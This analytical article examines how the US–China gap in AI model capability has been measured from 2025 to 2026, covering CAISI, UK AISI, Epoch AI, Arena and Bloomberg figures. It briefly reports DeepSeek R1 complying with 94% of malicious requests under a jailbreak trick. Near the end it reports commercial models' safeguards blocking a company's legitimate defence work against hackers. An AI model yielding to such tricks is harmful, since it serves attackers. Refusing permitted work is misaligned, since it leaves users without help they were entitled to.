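Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits Amodei's description of Sonnet's cost. But the argument depends heavily on its second step, that V3 was weaker than Sonnet. If V3 was as good, training it for one-eighth of Sonnet's cost would have beaten the trend by a factor of two or more. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat a later version of Sonnet on MATH-500, 90.2% to 78.3%, but solved fewer of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, 42.0% to 50.8%. Amodei's claim that V3 was roughly on trend is reasonable but unproven, since he did not publish Sonnet's exact cost.

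Amodei's description of V3 as close to American models "7-10 months older" also sounds worse for China than Sacks's three to six months, because Amodei counted from when the models were trained. Anthropic released Sonnet in June 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 in December, so the gap between releases was six months, at the top of Sacks's range.

Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls. He argued that DeepSeek had acquired many of its chips before the rules tightened and that the controls would matter more when training a frontier model took millions of chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued instead that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to work more efficiently. V3's careful handling of slow connections between chips gives that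 argument some support, but even efficient engineers could have made better models with more chips.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It tested R1, the May update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 on 19 benchmarks, along with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December follow-up. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model.

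| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| SMT 2025 (math) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |

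DeepSeek V3.1 was within about a point of the best American model on general knowledge but about 30 points behind on both hacking tests. GPT-5 and V3.1 both came out in August 2025, so the timing of the comparison was fair to DeepSeek.

R1 solved 25.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in CAISI's test, about half the share DeepSeek had reported. The results probably differed because CAISI had the models work as agents, which choose their own steps and use software tools, while DeepSeek had guided R1 through a fixed procedure. DeepSeek had listed tool use among R1's weaknesses. R1's apparent tie with o1 in fixing software was therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on its own.

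CAISI also found DeepSeek's models easier to misuse. When prompted with a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini also performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 at a 35% lower cost, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was fair for hacking but wrong for general knowledge, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI called the results preliminary. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the findings would help his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

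Such statements gave critics reason to suspect a political purpose. Eric Hartford, who makes open models with few safeguards, called the evaluation a "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that some benchmarks were private, so nobody else could repeat the tests, and that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models or given a method for its claim about cost per token.

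The objection to private benchmarks is sound, but the gap also appears on public ones such as Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. CAISI did include an open model, gpt-oss, and DeepSeek's V3.1 beat it on four of the six benchmarks in the table. The cost claim was about the price of reaching a similar score, not the price per token. Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models did slightly worse on some benchmarks, but "slightly" understates the gap on the hacking tests.

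### Huang's claim that China would win

On November 5, 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". He cited cheap, subsidized electricity for Chinese data centers and new regulations in American states. Within hours Nvidia published a softer statement in which he said that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win by racing ahead and attracting developers around the world.

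The original claim can't be tested because Huang gave no date and did not say what winning would mean. His reasons were about conditions for building data centers, where China's cheap power is a real advantage, and not about the quality of current models. "Nanoseconds" was a figure of speech, but it implied that China was still behind.

Huang had a large commercial interest in the subject. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export rules. It allowed sales again in August in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia wanted to sell better chips in China and argued that Chinese developers should keep building on American technology. Export controls look less useful if China is almost level anyway. In December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell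 the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

Huang had described the race as close well before November. In June, PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* described Sacks's estimate of three to six months as echoing Huang's view. The only new part in November was Huang's prediction that China would win, and Nvidia backed away from it the same day.

### Where the gap stood at the end of 2025

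Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on November 6, was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by the end of the year. It scored 93.1% on the SMT math test, slightly higher than GPT-5, which was then three months old. But it solved 56.2% of the software engineering tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, solved 66.7%. China's lag in software engineering was therefore more than five months.

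The claim that the gap had closed was therefore wrong for the best models overall, although it was nearly true in competition math. The estimate that China was three to six months behind was much better, but by the end of the year it was too short for software engineering and hacking. Experts told PolitiFact in January 2026 that China was "just months" behind, and later that year NIST put the usual American lead at roughly eight months. Sacks raised his own estimate to six to nine months in June 2026, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

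Amodei's account of V3 has held up well, but he was less accurate about R1. He expected that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models only for a short time, because the leaders would soon spend far more on training them. Ten months later, a second Chinese company had released a reasoning model that could compete with GPT-5 in math.

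## How the gap is measured in points, percentages and months

In April 2026, Stanford HAI put the American lead in AI models at 2.7%. On May 1, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro, DeepSeek's new open-weight model, was about eight months behind the best American models. The American lead sounds negligible in the first report and comfortable in the second. Both measurements were careful, but the organizations used different tests and units.

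### Score gaps and lags

Stanford HAI measures the gap as a difference in scores on one date, while CAISI measures it as a lag in time. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how fast the best American models are improving.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. The American frontier therefore rose by about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, a Chinese developer seven months behind would trail by nearly 8 points. If both countries progressed twice as fast, the same seven-month lag would be a gap of about 15 points.

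A single release can also widen the score gap without changing the lag. On April 20, 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, about six points below GPT-5.4 Pro. An American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had clearly passed Kimi's level in November 2025, so the lag was about five months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the score gap to almost eight points but left the lag at about five months.

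### Arena: 1,503 against 1,464

Stanford HAI's 2.7% figure comes from Arena, which converts users' votes on pairs of answers into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the highest-rated American model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503, and the highest-rated Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464.

The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. In the usual chess formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

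win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

For a difference of 39 points, 10^(−39/400) is about 0.80, and 1 divided by 1.80 is about 0.56, so users should prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, ignoring ties. The table applies the same formula to earlier dates.

| Date | Best American rating | Best Chinese rating | Difference | Implied American win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | about 1,320 | below 1,000 | over 300 | over 85% |
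| February 2025 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |

The percentage is much less informative. Stanford HAI apparently divided the 39 points by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. But the formula uses only the differences between ratings, so Arena could add any number to every rating without changing its predictions. The same 39-point lead would be 8.4% if Arena subtracted 1,000 from each rating and 1.6% if it added 1,000. Stanford HAI also gives two percentages for the 49-point lead of closed models over open-weight ones, 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, probably because it divided by a different rating each time.

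Some news reports compared the 2.7% with figures in other units. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in benchmark scores, whereas the 2.7% is based on Arena ratings.

Stanford HAI's description of the gap as "effectively closed" is fair for what Arena measures. Someone who used both models for a day might not notice a win rate of 56%. ByteDance's model was 17 points behind OpenAI's best, which was itself 22 points behind Anthropic's.

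However, Arena ratings measure which answers people like, and many requests are too easy to separate two strong models. Developers can also tune a model to the site. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues (2025) suggesting that developers might gain an advantage if they could try out several versions or train on Arena conversations. This doesn't necessarily favor China. Meta faced the most prominent criticism for it in 2025 and disputed the claims.

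### How CAISI turns test results into one score

CAISI gives models tasks with checkable answers and combines the results using item response theory, a method from the design of school exams that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The formula is p = σ(θ − δ), where p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ (sigma) converts the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability, which rises from near zero when ability is far below difficulty to 50% when the two are equal and near 100% when ability is far above.

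Nobody knows the models' abilities or the tasks' difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Because this method accounts for difficulty, CAISI can compare models that took partly different tests. For V4 Pro, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and math.

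GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. On CAISI's scale, which works like a chess rating, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of three to one.) With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds (10^(460/400)). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true multiple is probably between 11 and 18.

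The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's implied chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same difference in ability between two models can produce a small gap in scores on an easy test and a large one on a hard test. On tasks that V4 Pro solves nine times out of ten, GPT-5.5 can score at most ten percentage points higher. On tasks that V4 Pro usually fails, the gap can be 50 points.

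### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table gives CAISI's scores in percent, including those for GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
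|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
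| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition math | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition math | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition math | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

The math and science results alone support DeepSeek's claim, since V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of those five benchmarks and trailed it by one point on the other. But it trailed by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek's report included.

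Different settings probably don't explain the difference, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. Familiarity with public tests may explain part of it. PortBench is secret, and CAISI used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders may have seen, so developers would have had little chance to practice on either. But V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so the type of task must matter too. The math tests had also become too easy to separate the best models.

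The choice of tests changed the estimate by six months, far more than the statistical margin of error. That margin is 28 points, which corresponds to only about half a month, because American models gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 58 a month. The narrow error bars on CAISI's graph could easily make the lag look more certain than it is.

Using a single score also means assuming that a more capable model has the same advantage on every kind of task. But GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro tied on PUMaC, while GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many of the hacking challenges. The eight-month figure is an average across areas where the lag ranges from very little to much longer.

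### Objections to CAISI's method

Eric Hartford's 2025 objection to private benchmarks also applies to PortBench, but not to the public hacking benchmark, where V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by the most. A better objection to the hacking result is that CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% from a sample of the tasks.

The suspicion of political bias also remains, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it hard to pick tests on which a particular model would do badly. It also published results that favor DeepSeek, especially on cost. Neither point rules out bias in the original choice of benchmarks, but Epoch AI and the British government measured lags of a similar size.

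A more technical objection is that CAISI's settings may underestimate what a skilled user could get from any of the models. CAISI gives all models the same simple agent software and limits how much text they can process. Using the same conditions for everyone is reasonable, but developers often get higher scores with software tuned to their own models, and CAISI acknowledges that its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other people's. The prompt can also affect results. GLM-5.2's math scores were 5% to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that the model's developer had supplied.

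In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the leading American models with some safeguards turned off, which is the right way to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on, so for them the American lead in hacking may be smaller than in CAISI's scores.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

CAISI's other evaluations show how much a lag can depend on the choice of models and tests. In December 2025 NIST called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored 50.5% on one hacking test, compared with DeepSeek's 36.7%, but both scored 40% on another, and Kimi led by less than two points in software engineering.

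Epoch AI found a bigger improvement, from 138.5 to 145.1 on its index. That is about six months of progress at the recent American pace, although the two scores' margins of error just overlap. Epoch AI also gave a score of 145.3 to an Alibaba model from July 2025 that is missing from CAISI's table. Testers can overestimate the lag if they leave out one of the best Chinese models.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, so that would mean a lag of at most two months. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, a private test, far below even Opus 4.6. As with V4 Pro, the developer's description was much more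 favorable than the private test result.

Changes in CAISI's tests probably explain much of the apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six between its April and June reports. The GLM-5.2 assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks, and added a new hacking test. On the eight benchmarks the two models shared, GLM-5.2 was within about two points of V4 Pro on seven and clearly better only at hacking. With almost the same scores and a release date about two months later, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind.

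### Epoch AI's average of seven months

Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day, not just for days when a new model comes out. It takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher, under the one-point rule. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

Under this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a sufficiently better model, then drops. The 14-month maximum came just before DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 in May 2024. A company that compares its model with American ones on release day is therefore making the comparison when the timing most favors it.

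In mid-December 2025 the lag was eight months, because no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April. The best Chinese score was 145.3 and o3's was 146.8, both with margins of error of at least two points. If the Chinese model had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as equal to o3, and the lag could have been nearly three months shorter.

Epoch AI's latest update covers January 1 to May 28, 2026, and compares open-weight models with closed ones instead of China with the United States. The two comparisons are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind closed ones.

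The four-month figure cannot be compared with the earlier seven months, because Epoch AI used a more generous rule to get it. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Four months is therefore roughly the shortest lag that the data allow, rather than a best guess. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. A rough check also gives a lag longer than four months, since an 8-point gap at 1.1 points a month is about seven months.

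The gap between open-weight and closed models also did not narrow in early 2026. It had probably widened slightly, since an earlier Epoch AI study estimated that it averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

*State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave a lower estimate for an earlier date. It put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year. The company's index combined seven benchmarks, mostly of math, science, knowledge and short programming problems, the kinds of tests on which Chinese models have done best. The index included no long hacking task and nothing like PortBench.

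### The British tests of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Both open-weight models in the comparison were Chinese and the closed ones were American, so the results also serve as a comparison of the two countries.

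| Chinese model | Type of test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

V4 Pro did worse on the long attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even at release. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it had fewer long tests and could not tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

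The narrowing UK AISI found is better supported than the change between CAISI's two reports, because UK AISI compared models over time on the same 70 short tasks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because it did not tune its setup to them.

But the four-month lag measures how long China took to reach the American level of February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever measured, and the earlier lag is weak evidence of how long China will take to match them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in July but was well below the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

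UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking is similar to an earlier estimate for AI in general. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but that figure came from other organizations' data.

### What Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage measures

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% for May 2026 and 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3%.

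The 3% figure for the US lead appears to come from a single benchmark website, LiveBench, which tests models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 there and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, according to *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of 83.4, which rounds to 3%.

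This percentage is more meaningful than Stanford HAI's, because zero on LiveBench means that a model got nothing right. It still makes the gap look small when both scores are high. The Chinese model lost 18.9 of 100 possible points and the American one lost 16.6, so the Chinese model lost about 14% more. The 3% and the 14% are both correct. The 3% is a fair description for someone who wants help with ordinary questions, but the 14% may be more useful to a company that has to correct every mistake.

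The percentage also can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly the best LiveBench score is rising. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was the main reason Bloomberg Intelligence's gap fell to 6%, and CAISI, measuring time instead, put the same model six months behind. As a benchmark becomes too easy, the percentage gap will shrink even if the lag in months stays the same, because the leader has little room left to improve.

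Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the October result raised further doubts about whether the United States could keep its lead, but he warned that such rankings change. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The fall in the gap from 9% to 3% in a few months is good evidence that Chinese models had improved relative to American ones on LiveBench's tasks, but weak evidence about hacking or long software projects, where other tests had found larger gaps.

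### What all the measures miss

None of these measures covers every internal model. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or business reasons, which can make the measured lag too short. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 four months before releasing it. If the announced version was as good as the released one, the eight-month lag in mid-December 2025 becomes almost a year when counted from the announcement. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the measured lag is likely, but not certain, to be too short.

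Test questions can also leak into training data. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Private tests reduce this risk, but Arena, LiveBench and most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index are public. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, the index understates the true lag. Benchmarks can also contain invalid questions. Stanford HAI cites a review that found them in nine popular benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%.

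A ranking by ability ignores price, where Chinese models often do better. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. V4 Pro also scored slightly higher overall, 800 against 749. A buyer who wanted that level of ability at the lowest price therefore had good reason to choose V4 Pro, even though it was eight months behind the frontier. Price differences can be much larger on other tests. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long hacking test cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

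Price helps explain why businesses choose lower-scoring models. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that American systems were still more capable but that Chinese developers were increasingly winning customers worldwide by charging less. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to October 7 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third.

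Usage is not a reliable measure of usefulness either. OpenRouter ranks models by how much text they process, which favors cheap ones, and its ranking leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. High benchmark scores do not guarantee early popularity. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month, although Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on every benchmark in the comparison.

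## 2026: from "China has caught up" to new doubts

In the spring of 2026, American estimates usually put China 6 to 12 months behind. CAISI measured a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. According to AEI, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing that people generally considered China to be about seven months behind.

Many observers expected the gap to last because Chinese developers were short of chips. In early July the research firm SemiAnalysis called them "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June, and Fortune (2026) reported that analysts did not expect an equally powerful Chinese model until early 2027. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July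 16.

### Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). That made it the largest open-weight model yet. Like V3, it uses only a few of its experts at a time, 16 of 896. Customers could use it immediately, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by July 27.

Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. K3 also ranked first in Arena's web development ranking, with 1,678 points to Fable 5's 1,634, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 44-point lead means that users would prefer K3's web page to Fable 5's about 56% of the time.

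Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks, some of which appear in the table. Scores are percentages or points out of 100, except the GDPval-AA score, which is a chess-style rating.

| Benchmark | What it tests | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | Long software projects | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| FrontierSWE | Difficult software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
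| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| OmniDocBench | Reading scanned documents | 91.1 | 89.8 | 85.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| GDPval-AA | Professional office work | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 |

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and ahead of Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" both Fable 5 and Sol, and that users would notice the difference.

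The choice of benchmarks probably made K3 look stronger than it was. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks test vision or agentic work, and none tests hacking or advanced mathematics. Epoch AI found that K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Some of Fable 5's scores may also be too low, because Opus 4.8 handled the requests that Fable 5 refused.

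K3 was cheaper than its rivals, but not by as much as some people said. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), technology specialist Alvin Graylin said that Chinese companies charged a tenth of what the best American models cost. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task, about a third of Fable 5's $2.75 and only 10% less than Sol's $1.06, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

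### "A matter of weeks"

The day after Kimi K3's release, David Sacks wrote that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In June he had put the American lead at six to nine months. His evidence was K3's first place in Arena's web development ranking, which is a narrow test. He was again arguing against regulation.

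Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went further, saying America's "commanding lead" was gone. The article was milder than its headline, saying that K3 had caught up with models that had been the American frontier "just weeks ago" and that newer American models might restore some of the lead. The headline was wrong, because Fable 5 and Sol were both available and ranked higher than K3.

Ryan Fedasiuk, an American Enterprise Institute fellow who had led CSET's 2021 study of Chinese military purchases, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind, and that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

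Artificial Analysis's index supports his number. K3 ranked between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Fable 5, which was 37 days older, so its lag was five to seven weeks. But scaling01 got a much longer lag from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 estimated it at 155.5 from individual benchmark results, which placed K3 between two American models from February and March.

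| Index | Lag behind the nearest American models | Lag between trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (estimated score) | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

For the last column, scaling01 fitted a curve or line to each country's best scores over time and measured the gap between the two in months. This makes the result less dependent on one unusually good release but would hide a real change in China's rate of progress.

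The indexes disagree mainly because they give weight to different tasks. Agent work and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 was good at both. Epoch AI's index accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, which makes it a better measure of general capability. Its estimate of K3's score has a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. Even the top of that range would put K3 between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, a lag of roughly three to four months.

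Other specialists also estimated the gap in months. The newsletter Interconnects wrote that it had shrunk from six to nine months to perhaps three to five. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated four months or more, with a median guess of six. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that American models improved more each month than before.

Fedasiuk was therefore right about one popular index and wrong about general capability. The evidence that K3 suddenly shortened the lag is weak too. Moonshot was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index in April, with K2.6, and again in July, with K3. K3 was much better than K2.6, but American models had also improved.

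Fedasiuk's estimate had more basis in test results than DW's claim that China had gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind, seemingly in the blink of an eye. The longest lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months.

### Hacking tests and restricted models

A week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. The first test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

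| Result | K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser test | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The exact percentages come from The Decoder. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score is based on the browser test alone. Still, the gap is far too large to fit the claim that China had caught up in this field.

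As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which can matter a great deal to customers. According to Duncan in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, hackers attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company tried to defend itself with commercial AI tools, but the tools' safeguards got in the way. It used a Chinese model instead, which was weaker but more useful to the company.

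The American government had also made the gap between released models look smaller. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the government had Fable 5 and the related Mythos model abruptly withdrawn a month before K3 came out. Duncan wrote that officials, worried about hackers, delayed the public release of the latest American models by several weeks. Anthropic still limited its strongest hacking model, Mythos 5, to a few organizations.

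Some American models that K3 might have been compared with in July were therefore unfinished, delayed or restricted. Scaling01 thought nobody would have said China was catching up if OpenAI and Anthropic had already released their next models. Chan and Castillo reported that by mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The later drop does not mean the July ranking was wrong.

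### How much came from distillation

In February, five months before K3 came out, Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling American models, according to International Intrigue. Axios reported that Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of training on millions of exchanges with American models. In April the White House said China was doing this on an "industrial scale". After K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Chinese government called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying".

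Moonshot instead credited K3's strength to changes in the model's design and better training methods and data, which it said together let K3 get about 2.5 times as much out of the same compute as Kimi K2. That is the company's own estimate, and it does not rule out distillation, since a developer can improve a model's design and also train it on another model's answers.

Two American experts agreed with Moonshot on this point. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that distillation could not explain K3's performance. His opinion is somewhat more credible because OpenAI had accused Chinese developers of distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote that K3 proved Chinese capabilities were "real, not just derived from distillation". His claim is too strong, because test scores cannot show how a developer achieved them.

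The timing is better evidence for Ball's view. When K3 came out, Fable 5 was only five weeks old and Sol a week old, so Moonshot had little time to copy either. But it could have used older American models, and International Intrigue noted an argument that a few well-chosen examples of reasoning may be enough.

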